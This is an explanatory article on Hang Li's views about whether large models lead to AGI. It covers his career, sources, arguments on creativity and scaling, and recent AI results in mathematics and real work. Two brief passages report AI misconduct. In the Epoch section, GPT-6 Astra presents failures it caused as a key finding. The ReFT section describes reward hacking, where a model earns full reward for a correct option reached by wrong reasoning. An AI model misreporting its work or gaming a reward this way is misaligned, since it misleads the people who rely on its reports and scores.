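# Hang Li on the path to AGI and the limits of large models

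## Who is Hang Li, and where has he stated his views?

Hang Li (李航) is a computer scientist in Beijing. He thinks that large models, the very big neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the right direction for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the broad range of things people can do. He also thinks large models may never realise some aspects of human intelligence.

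He gave that answer at a panel discussion in Beijing in March 2024, when the moderator asked whether the current direction of large models was a sufficient condition for AGI. Li replied that existing models "are in the right direction and are an important way to AGI", but that there might be parts of human intelligence they cannot realise. He did not claim that large models are the only route to AGI or predict that they will fail. The English wording is from *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), a translation in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

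He has said rather little about AGI as such. His reputation rests on search engines, language processing and a textbook.

### Career

Li earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Kyoto University in 1988 and a master's in 1990, then a doctorate in computer science from the University of Tokyo in 1998. According to *Hang Li's homepage*, he worked at the research laboratory of the Japanese electronics company NEC from 1990 to 2001 and at Microsoft Research Asia from 2001 to 2012. He then spent five years at Noah's Ark Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Huawei, and joined ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, in 2017.

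The China Computer Federation (CCF) gave Li its 2023 AI award, run jointly with the US-based Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), for work in information retrieval, natural language processing and statistical machine learning (CCF, 2024). At ByteDance, for example, Li's team wanted to use clicks to train the search ranking in Toutiao, the company's news app. People tend to click whatever is at the top of the list, so clicks reflect a result's position as well as its relevance. Li explained in an interview with ACM (2023) that the team's algorithm removes the effect of position during training.

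Chinese students know Hang Li mostly for his textbook *Machine Learning Methods*, earlier titled *Statistical Learning Methods*, which has sold over 360,000 copies and is nicknamed the "Blue Bible". The sales figure comes from Tsinghua AIR's staff profile, *Hang Li*, which also credits him with more than 160 research papers. A second Chinese edition appeared in 2025, a year after an English translation.

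ByteDance's research division, Seed, develops the large models behind the chatbot Doubao and other consumer products, which have hundreds of millions of users according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). Li directed the company's older AI Lab and then became head of research. In January 2023 he told ACM that he led teams in language processing, robotics, AI for science and responsible AI. His homepage later listed him at Seed and mentioned only the last three. *Li Hang, head of ByteDance AI Lab, resigns*, an article on the Chinese news site AI在线 that relays unnamed bloggers, may explain the difference. It reports that the groups for language models and video generation moved from the AI Lab to Seed from 2023 on.

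This gives Li two competing interests. His employer sells large models, so he has a reason to call them the right direction. He also has a reason, perhaps a weaker one, to say that language models alone are not enough, because he runs robotics and science teams alongside the language-model team. Neither interest shows that he is wrong, and nothing on record suggests that he slanted his answers.

He has since changed jobs. The Tsinghua profile describes him as Chief Scientist and Distinguished Visiting Professor at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) and refers to his ByteDance work in the past tense. Tsinghua AIR's *Research Team* still listed him in that post in late November 2026. It is unclear when he moved. Taibo's *Li Hang, the head of ByteAI Lab, has officially stepped down* (2025) reported in June 2025, citing unnamed informants, that he had given up the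 AI Lab and become a consultant. But in March 2026 his homepage still listed him as leading teams at Seed, though he may not have updated it.

### What large models are and how they learn

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large model has so many parameters, and has learned from such broad data, that people can use it for many different tasks. A large language model is a large model that learned mainly from text, and its basic operation is next-word prediction. Given the unfinished sentence "She put the kettle on to make some", the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, such as 0.7 to "tea", 0.1 to "coffee" and almost nothing to "gravel". It draws one entry according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. The article on large language models in the Open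 Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) describes this loop and specifies that the units are "tokens", which can be whole words or pieces of words.

Training uses the same operation on text that people have already written, where the next word is known. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. If that word was "tea", a probability of 0.7 gives a penalty of about 0.36, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the penalty across an enormous amount of text. Nobody programs in rules of grammar or facts about kettles, so the model learned any that it has because they helped it predict the next word.

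Almost all large language models use the Transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Its central mechanism is attention. For each word, the network computes weights over the other words available to it, and uses these weights to blend information from them into its representation of the current word. In "The bottle would not fit in the bag because it was too tall", a well-trained network can put a large weight on "bottle" when it processes "it". Older recurrent networks processed text one word at a time, while a Transformer can do much of its training computation for all the words at once, which suits modern chips. The largest models have a trillion parameters or more, according to OECS. Transformers are also used beyond text. At the Beijing panel, Li said that the main innovation in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was to replace an older type of network with a Transformer.

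The reason companies keep building bigger Transformers is the scaling law, an observed regularity in how the prediction error falls. Shu, Li and colleagues, in *Large Language Models*, a survey from Fudan University (this Li is Ruixiao Li), state it in terms of perplexity, which decreases predictably as parameters and training data grow. Perplexity measures how unsure the model is: at a perplexity of 20 it is as unsure as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. A common way to write the law for the prediction penalty is

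penalty ≈ E + A / N^α

where N is the number of parameters, E is the part that no amount of size removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Suppose that α is 0.1, a value picked here only for the arithmetic. Ten times as many parameters then cut the removable part of the penalty by about a fifth, and a hundred times as many cut it by a little over a third. The gains are steady and they get expensive. The law also concerns prediction error only, so it does not by itself tell anyone which abilities will appear at which size.

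A multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text. One way to train it is on pairs of pictures and captions, so that it learns to associate the word "dog" with what dogs look like. A product that Li described to ACM shows why this is useful. The Dali Smart Lamp, which ByteDance released in 2020, is a desk lamp for schoolchildren with cameras and a microphone. A child points at a word in a book and asks, "Dali Dali, what does it mean?" The lamp needs the image to identify which word the child means. Its dialogue system combined several models for different jobs, whereas a multimodal model can process the picture and the question together.

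Reinforcement learning, the last of the basic ideas, works without a known correct answer at each step. The system tries something, receives a reward if the result is good, and adjusts itself to make whatever led to the reward more likely. For example, a simulated robot might have to find a chair in a flat it has never seen. One could let the robot wander thousands of times, reward it whenever it reaches the chair, and strengthen the choices that came before. Li's robotics team won a contest of this sort in 2022. The same method works on language models. The model writes ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, a checker marks three of them correct, and training makes the steps in those three more likely. Li co-authored a 2024 paper on teaching models to reason with reinforcement learning.

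### Where he has stated his views

Four public statements carry nearly everything that Li is on record as thinking about the future of large models.

The earliest is *Language Models: Past, Present, and Future*, an article in ACM's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*. Li is its only author. It is an overview for computer scientists in general, covering the achievements of language modelling and what its summary calls "fundamental challenges". Li told ACM that he wrote it in 2021, and it came out in July 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. (His homepage mistakenly dates it to 2023, but the volume and issue number given there belong to July 2022.) Because it is a considered text in his own words, it is good evidence of what he believed in 2021, but it is weak evidence on anything that depends on how capable the models are.

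The next source is the ACM interview of 24 January 2023, in which Li answers four questions in English, so his words are untranslated. He had by then seen ChatGPT, which he called a big success that "again demonstrates the great potential of language modeling for AI". In the next sentence he said that the limitations of the approach were also evident and referred back to his article, so ChatGPT had not made him withdraw his earlier criticism. The interview is short and belongs to a series that introduces ACM's members to one another, so nobody pressed him on his answers. Asked where machine learning would make progress in the near future, he said he could not predict and offered hopes instead.

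The Beijing panel of March 2024 is the only one of the four in which he talks about AGI at any length, but its wording is the least reliable. The Intellectual (知识分子), a non-profit that runs discussions on science, hosted the panel. Its editor-in-chief, the evolutionary biologist Zhou Zhonghe, asked the questions. The other speakers were Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua University who advises the Chinese government, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhang is more confident about large models than Li and openly contradicted him several times. According to Bit Wise, an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, all the panellists had also attended an international meeting on AI safety in Beijing that month, which drafted a statement on red lines for AI.

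The discussion took place in Chinese. Bit Wise's English version of 10 May 2024 is a machine-assisted translation that someone "manually checked for obvious errors only", and some errors remain. In one of Zhang's answers, for instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun appears as "Yang Likun", a transcription of his Chinese name. Readers can probably trust the general drift of Li's answers, because he makes his main points more than once and in different words, but they can't safely rely on an argument that depends on a single English word of his.

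The selection of highlights that precedes the full translation can also mislead. It joins Li's answer about sufficiency to his reply to a later question about the human brain, and omits the first sentence of that reply, in which Li said that his view "does not conflict with the current large model route". Without that sentence, his hope of imitating the brain reads like a reservation about large models. Quotations should therefore come from the full translation.

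*A General Framework of AI Agents* is the most recent of the four sources, published in the *Journal of Computer Science and Technology*, again with Li as sole author. It covers AI agents, systems that pursue a task over several steps by reasoning, using tools and acting. Li calls it a perspective paper. It summarises existing work, proposes a general scheme for agents and compares that scheme with the human brain. Like the 2022 article, it is a deliberate statement, but it is about how to build agents, and its abstract does not mention AGI. Several of the agents that Li says fit his scheme also come from ByteDance Seed, so they illustrate the scheme more than they test it. The paper is safest to cite by its DOI, 10.1007/s11390-025-5951-5, because Li's homepage gives volume 40 and the year 2026, which do not match.

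A limited search in English and Chinese found no talk or interview by Li from 2025 or 2026, though one may well exist. The closest source is an October 2025 lecture, *The Framework and Mechanism of AI Agents*, by Yuan Lin, a ByteDance researcher who has written several papers with Li. Lin (2025) covered some of their joint work on agents and memory, but the opinions are Lin's. Li's most direct remarks about AGI therefore date from when GPT-4 and Sora were the main systems under discussion, and he may have changed his mind since.

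Li has also co-authored many ByteDance papers on robots, mathematical proof, memory and other subjects. These are good evidence of what particular systems could do, but poor evidence of what Li himself believes. This is especially true of the large robotics reports, some of which list their authors alphabetically, so readers can't tell who argued for what. The papers with two or three authors are better evidence of his interests, but any claim in them about a method's promise is still a joint one, and a co-author may have written it.

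## What does he mean by intelligence and AGI, and when does he expect it?

At the Beijing panel in March 2024, Li said that AGI has no strict definition, and he did not propose one. He divided human abilities into tasks and what he calls "life phenomena", which are emotion, creativity and free will. He thinks AI can do nearly all of the tasks but can only approximate the life phenomena. His answer on timing therefore depends on what AGI covers. AI that does well on tasks could arrive within five years of the panel, by 2029. AI that matches people's imagination and their understanding of the world would take longer than ten or twenty years.

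### The argument

Li did not set this out as a formal argument. The moderator asked whether machines could completely replace human creativity, and later how far away AGI was, and Li made much the same points both times. In Bit Wise's translation they come to this:

1. If people can define a task, label data for it and set criteria for judging the result, AI can basically do it.
2. Emotion, creativity and free will are life phenomena and not tasks.
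3. AI can therefore approximate human intelligence in these respects but cannot fully realise it.

Translating from Chinese to English meets all the conditions in the first premise. The task is clear, millions of sentences have known translations, and a bilingual reader can say which of two versions is better. Having an idea that nobody has had before does not obviously meet any of these conditions.

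Li credited the first premise to John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design early electronic computers. He seems to have had in mind a remark that the physicist E. T. Jaynes heard von Neumann make at a Princeton lecture in 1948 and later recounted in the book *Probability Theory*. A listener had objected that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann answered that if the listener would say precisely what a machine could not do, he could always make a machine that did it. Li added the conditions about data and scoring, presumably because a machine-learning system gets its skill from examples and scores and does not need a programmer to describe every step.

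The original remark is a little awkward for Li, because von Neumann made it in reply to someone who, like Li, thought a human ability was out of reach for machines. If Li could say exactly what a creative person does that a model doesn't, he would have mostly defined a task. Otherwise, it is hard to see how anyone could show that the model lacks it.

The argument also has a gap, because its first premise is about tasks and so implies nothing about things that aren't tasks. Li needs a further premise, and he gave one in a single sentence, saying that realising emotions on a machine "is equivalent to creating a living person". He said the same of creativity and free will, and gave no reasons. The idea is somewhat plausible for emotion, since fear comes with a racing heart and a body that can be harmed. It is much less plausible for creativity, because people normally judge creativity by what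 someone makes. Readers can call a poem original without knowing anything about the poet's body.

It is unclear whether Li meant that AI struggles with the three aspects now or that it can never handle them. He called them "currently difficult" for AI, then said that AI "cannot handle them", though the difference may come from the translation. His longer timeline fits the first reading better, because there is little point in saying that something won't happen within twenty years if it can never happen.

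He didn't define intelligence either. He said that emotion, creativity and free will are "not pure intelligence", yet he also listed them among the ways models fall short of human intelligence. The most natural reading is that pure intelligence is the ability to do tasks and human intelligence is that ability plus life phenomena such as these, though Li never put it in those words.

### Is emotion a reward function?

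Zhang Hongjiang, the panellist who is more confident about large models, accepted what Li said about creativity and free will but disagreed about emotion. He suggested that emotion works as a reward function for people, and that a model with enough data could learn it. A reward function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, and a reinforcement learning system learns to increase that number. On this view, pleasure and disgust teach people what to seek and what to avoid.

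Nobody can read such numbers off a person's brain, but researchers can estimate them from choices. A standard method is to show people pairs of options and assume that

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the hidden reward. If A and B have equal rewards, the probability is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 2, it is about 0.88. Training then adjusts a neural network until its values of r predict the choices that people actually made. AI companies have used this method to train chatbots on human ratings. Zhang didn't go into the method, but it shows that his proposal is practical. His own comparison was with materials science, where complex molecular materials are almost impossible to calculate from equations and large models can simulate them instead.

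If this works, much of emotion becomes a definable task, such as predicting what will frighten or please someone. But Zhang claimed only that AI "may have the potential to simulate emotions", and Li had already granted that models can approximate them. The remaining question between them is whether a perfect simulation would still lack something, and no performance test would settle it. It might, since a person can learn to predict exactly which films make a friend cry without feeling sad at any of them. To rule that out, Zhang would have to argue that an emotion is nothing more than a reward function steering a system's behaviour, and he didn't.

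Free will is even harder to test, because Li did not explain what he meant by it and philosophers disagree about whether people have it. Creativity is the only life phenomenon we now have a lot of evidence on.

### Mathematics: creativity or a definable task?

At the panel, Li predicted that AI would be able to prove theorems. He said that Terence Tao and other mathematicians had begun to write out proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so that AI could learn from them. He gave no date, and he did not say that AI would solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve.

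By late 2026 AI had solved many open math problems. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

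*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best measure of the overall scale. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

Li was right about theorem proving, and his first premise helps explain why. Theorem proving is about as definable as a task can be, because a conjecture is a precise statement, the existing literature is full of example proofs, and Lean can score an attempt automatically. The model still made progress on only about 9% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so defining a task well doesn't guarantee a solution, though mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either.

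Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, which may take little creativity to find. One exception is enough to refute a general statement, and a computer can try millions of candidates. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. OpenAI's proofs also didn't each require a vast search. They took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per proof.

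Mathematicians who knew the problems also saw real ideas in the answers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called the solutions to two very different problems "deeply creative". Both used a trick from Sauer's own work, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. If the model only borrowed this trick, then most human mathematicians are borrowing too, since, as Sauer also noted, they proverbially have just a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Some of the ideas were new. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new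 construction.

If creativity means finding a surprising idea that solves a stated problem, then AI had it within three years of the panel. Li's division fails here, because the same proof is both a creative achievement and a completed task. He could keep the division by replying that anything a checker can score was never real creativity, but that would make AI uncreative by definition, and his claim would no longer be a prediction about what AI will do.

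A better defence uses a distinction that the technology-policy scholar Xue Lan made on the same panel, borrowing from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In normal science, researchers solve puzzles within a framework they already accept. Xue thought that AI may replace many of these researchers, but that it would be much harder to replace the people who discover new problems and challenge the framework. All of OpenAI's 372 results answer questions that people had already asked, so they aren't evidence either way about whether AI can come up with good questions.

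In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners raised a different objection. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), which they signed, accepts that AI can now solve major problems but argues that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Someone who works on a problem for years often develops a theory that other people can use, and a proof that nobody has understood is worth less. Aaronson similarly argues that if mathematicians understood all the clever ideas in the 372 papers, they could put those ideas to many new uses, which is a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. He adds that this reason disappears for anyone who is happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

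This gives some support to Li's emphasis on scoring, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, but no computer check shows whether it has taught anyone anything. It doesn't help him on creativity, since a proof that no human reader understands can still be original.

### Work that is hard to score

Most jobs are more like the work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, than like proving theorems. Epoch has tested whether models could do its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff graded the results by hand against a rubric listing what they would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

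The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would reject or send back all of that work. The points the models missed could also be the hard ones. In a pilot experiment, for instance, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

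Epoch published a second round on 17 November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

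This pattern fits Li's argument fairly well. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse at work that called for judgement. But Epoch's tasks are definable in Li's sense, since Epoch described them and its staff could score the results. A person has to do that scoring, however, which is far too slow for a model that needs to practise thousands of times. Perhaps the premise should be that AI does well where scoring is fast and automatic, which is a narrower claim than Li's.

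Even that version has an exception. Epoch's InnovationEval asks models to discover a new technique for training AI, and compares the resulting performance gain with that of a technique from a recent human-written paper the models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts reached only 15% of the human technique's gain, despite a simple numerical score and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These early results cover only one technique and may not generalise, but they show that a clear score is not always enough, at least for now. It would be a mistake to defend the premise by saying that the task was not defined well enough, because then no failure could count against it.

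The boundary is also moving quickly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in under six weeks.

### His timelines

Li took his short timeline from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. He cited Huang's prediction, made earlier that month, that within five years AI would do well on any test people could set for it. Li agreed that AGI "may be realized within five years", but only if AGI is defined in a specific way like this. This conditional remark does not mean that Li expects AGI by 2029.

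Li's own timeline is longer. He thought that AI would not match people's ability to understand the world, daydream and imagine "within ten or twenty years". That rules out the years before 2034, or before 2044 using the larger number. He didn't say when he thought it would happen.

This seems to conflict with Li's answer earlier in the discussion, when he said he shared Zhang's feeling that AI was beginning to understand common sense and physical laws. The two answers are compatible if beginning to understand the world is still a long way from understanding it as people do, and the rest of his answer suggests this. He said that the video generator Sora was not yet 3D and did not accurately grasp that one thing was a car and another a road, because it only processed pixels. Still, it is odd to say that a system is starting to understand physical laws when it can't reliably tell a car from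 a road. Xue had also opened the panel by saying that Sora showed a certain degree of imagination, and nobody returned to this when Li later said that matching human imagination would take more than ten or twenty years.

The five-year date is not unusual among forecasts from November 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had recently expected a much longer wait, now thinks AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). In a debate that Patel published that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

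All of these forecasts are about work, so none of them directly contradicts what Li said about daydreaming and imagination. But if Patel is right, AI will be writing as well as the best novelists several years before 2034. Li's longer timeline could then be right only if it is about what goes on inside the machine, and he has not said how anyone would check that.

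## Does he think scaling large models leads to AGI?

Li thinks so only in part. He expects that scaling up models and their training data will take AI much further, and in March 2024 he saw no limit to it yet. But he thinks it may still leave out some of human intelligence, such as emotion and free will. He also thought that the models of 2024 contained too little knowledge of the physical world. To fix this, he proposed combining language with images and other kinds of data, which he regarded as further scaling.

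### Scaling and the Transformer

Zhang Hongjiang told the Beijing panel that people who expect scaling to hit its limits soon "are actually not real practitioners". Li, himself a practitioner, agreed that the limits were not in sight. He said he believed in "the potential of Scaling Law" (Bit Wise's translation), and later told an audience member that advancing the technology would take a lot of money to scale the models.

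He argued for the Transformer by saying that scientists are always looking for something better, and some alternatives look good at a small scale, but none had beaten it once researchers scaled them up. The scaling law shows how this can happen. Suppose, as an illustration, that the removable part of the prediction penalty is 10 / N^0.1 for a Transformer with N parameters and 6 / N^0.07 for a rival. With a million parameters the rival is better, at 2.28 against 2.51. With 100 billion it is worse, at 1.02 against 0.79, because its penalty falls more slowly. The curves cross at about 25 million parameters, so a lab that tested only smaller models would pick the design that does worse at scale.

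In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay and colleagues at Google trained ten model designs at a range of sizes. Their ranking changed with size, and the plain Transformer scaled best.

The design has changed since Li spoke. *Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces three of every four attention layers with a less computationally demanding mechanism and reports better results than full attention in matched comparisons. The remaining quarter still use ordinary attention, so this modifies the Transformer more than it replaces it.

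Xue Lan worried that the field was ignoring better paths because it had already committed to this one. Zhang welcomed the commitment and compared the Transformer to alternating current, which became the standard and left direct current to batteries. Xue later replied that electric cars could once compete with petrol cars, were then neglected for decades, and are now doing very well. Zhang's example also weakens his argument, because China now sends power across the country on high-voltage direct current lines.

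Xue's warning weakens Li's evidence. A rival has to beat both the Transformer's design and years of tuning, software and chips that suit it, so losing doesn't prove that the rival is worse in principle. Li said only that the search continues.

### What was missing from Sora

Li followed video generation as a competitor. He said ByteDance's PixelDance outperformed Runway and the other leading systems until OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024, and his first feeling was that his side needed to work faster. He thought Sora still lacked 3D structure and object semantics, such as the ability to tell a car from a road.

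His example was that someone who sees a person from the front can imagine the back of their head. Sora, a Transformer, instead learned to remove noise from compressed videos cut into small blocks of space and time, according to OpenAI's report *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024). It makes a new video by starting with pure noise and removing it. Nothing in this procedure makes the model construct a whole head before showing it. Sora could show a woman turning round because many people turn round in videos, but it had no fixed head that a viewer could inspect from any side.

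Li probably went too far when he said that Sora "just processes pixels and data". OpenAI reports that people and objects in Sora's videos move consistently through 3D space as the camera moves, and credits this to scale alone. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) examined a similar system, an image generator trained only on flat pictures. They could tell from its internal activity how far away things were and which pixels belonged to the main object, and changing that activity changed the picture.

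Better evidence for Li's view came from his own company. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simple simulated scenes of moving and colliding objects, where the correct outcome is known exactly. Bigger models and more data gave near-perfect predictions for situations like those in training, but not for situations outside that range. The models seemed to copy the closest example they had seen, matching by colour first and shape last, which suggests they had not learned what a ball is.

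Newer systems do much of what Li asked for. Meta's SAM 3D, released in November 2025, reconstructs a whole object or human body from one photograph. The side hidden from the camera is a guess, but people also have to guess what the back of a stranger's head looks like. Marble, released the same month by the start-up World Labs, turns text or a picture into a 3D world that users can move through and export.

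Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is harder to reconcile with his view. It generates a scene frame by frame while a user walks around in it. When DeepMind announced it in August 2025, the scene stayed consistent for only a few minutes. Google opened it to some subscribers in January 2026. Genie 3 has no explicit 3D model, so some of the consistency that Li wanted from 3D generation came from training on video. ByteDance has also continued to work on video generation. A list of papers on Hugging Face includes Seedance 1.5 pro, which generates sound and pictures together, and its successor, Seedance 2.0.

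### LeCun's objection

The speakers attributed different objections to Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who was not on the panel. The moderator said LeCun thought that training on text alone could not reach human intelligence. Zhang said LeCun thought that data-driven systems have no real reasoning or learning abilities. Li, who had talked to LeCun in Hong Kong the year before, said LeCun had told him that large models lack world models, which are internal representations of how the world works that let a system predict what will happen.

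The complaint about text comes with some arithmetic, which LeCun gave in public talks and posts in early 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves have two million fibres in total and each carries about 10 bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10^15 bytes

of visual data. A large language model of the time had trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, roughly a fiftieth as much. Much of what the eye receives is repetitive, so the comparison flatters the child, but it is a reasonable argument that text leaves a lot out.

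Li's answer works well against this version, because if the problem is missing data, the obvious thing to try is adding it. He said that combining vision, language and other information would bring models closer to a world model, and that "we will go down the road of Scaling Law".

It works less well against LeCun's full view. LeCun also thinks predicting every pixel is the wrong way to learn about the world, because most details are unpredictable and don't matter. Someone crossing a road needs to know whether the car will stop, not how the light will move across its windscreen. He wants models that predict a simplified description of what comes next. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned to do this from more than a million hours of video, and after another 62 hours of robot data it could plan how to pick up and move objects in unfamiliar labs. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company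 that builds such models.

Zhang disagreed with LeCun. He said the limit was still far away, that the current problem might be a shortage of data, and that the field was moving towards AGI as he defined it. He also argued, borrowing a line from Richard Feynman, that a system that can create something understands it. The physics experiments by Kang and colleagues are a fairly direct counterexample, because their models created convincing videos without learning the rule behind them.

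### Can one big model do everything?

Li and Zhang argued longest about business. Li said that companies often don't need a model as large as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. If GPT-4 and a small model both score 90 points on a specialised job, the small one may be the better choice because it costs less. Zhang thought the small model would more likely score 70, and that a large model scoring 90 would displace it. He said that after ChatGPT came out, "all kinds of translation software died".

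Li replied that some American companies had found GPT-4 expensive and hard to adapt to their field. Zhang answered that GPT-4 hadn't reached 90 points yet, then. This is a weak reply, because any failure of a large model could be excused by saying that the next one will do better. It also doesn't address cost, which matters even when both models score 90. Li conceded that a dominant general model is hard to displace, as Google is in search, but he said "I don't really believe that one single big model can do everything".

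A paper from Li's group partly supports both men's views. In *ReFT*, Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on school maths problems. It got 81.2% of a standard test right when it wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a second model picked the best, and 75.3% with one attempt. GPT-3.5-turbo, the general model behind the free ChatGPT, scored 78.0%, and GPT-4 scored 97.0%.

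Later work supports Zhang on ability. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025), which Li lists among his own papers, connected a general-purpose language model to the proof checker Lean. The combined system solved 95.9% of a standard set of problems, more than any earlier system, including models trained specially for such proofs. Li's point about cost still holds, but it concerns markets and has little bearing on whether large models lead to AGI.

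### Reasoning

Li said almost nothing about reasoning at the panel. His clearest criticism of how neural networks reason is in *A Neural-Symbolic Approach to Natural Language Understanding*, a 2022 paper he wrote with three colleagues. They argued that neural networks are good at reasoning by analogy but can do much worse when a question needs logic, including arithmetic. Their solution was to have a network write a small program that ordinary software then runs.

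ReFT, published in January 2024, took another approach and trained the model itself to reason better. One of its problems is about Weng, who earns $12 an hour babysitting and works for 50 minutes. One can multiply $12 by 50/60, or work out that she earns 20 cents a minute and multiply by 50. Both give $10. Standard training shows the model one written solution and rewards it for imitating that. ReFT starts the same way, for a couple of passes through the data, and then lets the model write its own solutions. The reward is

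- 1 if the final answer is correct,
- 0.1 if it is wrong but is at least a number,
- 0 if there is no answer to extract,

minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. When the researchers removed the penalty, accuracy collapsed to zero.

With the same training questions, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 43.6% to 53.3% when it reasoned in words, and from 63.7% to 75.3% when it wrote programs. A comparison method that learned only from the model's correct solutions reached 44.7% when reasoning in words, which suggests that learning from mistakes helped.

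ReFT also had a flaw that Luong and colleagues call reward hacking: on multiple-choice questions, the model could receive full reward for a correct answer despite wrong reasoning. One question asked for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm, which is 198 square cm. The model multiplied 18 by 22 and got 344, halved it to 172, and then chose option C, which was 198. With both of their models, ReFT's advantage over standard training grew when Luong and colleagues removed the options and asked for a number.

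*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats ReFT as a separate method, between imitation and pure reinforcement learning. The approach soon became much bigger. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, wrote out internal reasoning before it answered. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and reported that an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning without a warm-up had improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a hard school mathematics competition. Luong and colleagues had listed a warm-up-free method as future work, but DeepSeek may not have got the idea from them, since it published its own reinforcement learning method for maths only weeks after ReFT.

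These early reasoning models were still brittle. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), a paper on Doubao's research site, changed a phrase in primary-school problems so that the familiar solution no longer worked. Scores for o1 and R1 fell by as much as 60%. Peiyang Song, who worked on a survey of reasoning failures, told Hughes in *Not how you build a digital mind* that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures". Another interviewee, Nanni, said "we've basically found the limits of transformers".

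Nanni's verdict is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of late 2026, because a system that proves the Unique Games Conjecture can reason logically, even if it gets other things wrong. Song's is more defensible, because reinforcement learning changes how models train, not only their size, and the models that Epoch AI tested in November still made poor judgements in open-ended research. But the 2022 complaint is out of date as a claim about logic and arithmetic. Li seems to have moved on as well. In his *General Framework of AI Agents*, the language model does the reasoning, and one builds the agent through reinforcement learning.

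### Among Chinese researchers

Li's position is a moderate one in China. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, rejects the large-model route. He compares large models to parrots, which repeat what they hear, and would rather build something like the crows that learned to drop nuts in front of cars and collect them when the traffic stops. The crows learned this from very few examples, none of them labeled. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is confident in large models. Li is closer to Huang on what to build now, because he would keep scaling, but he agrees with Zhu that today's models lack something animals and people get from living in the world.

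## What does he want to add from the human brain and from AI agents?

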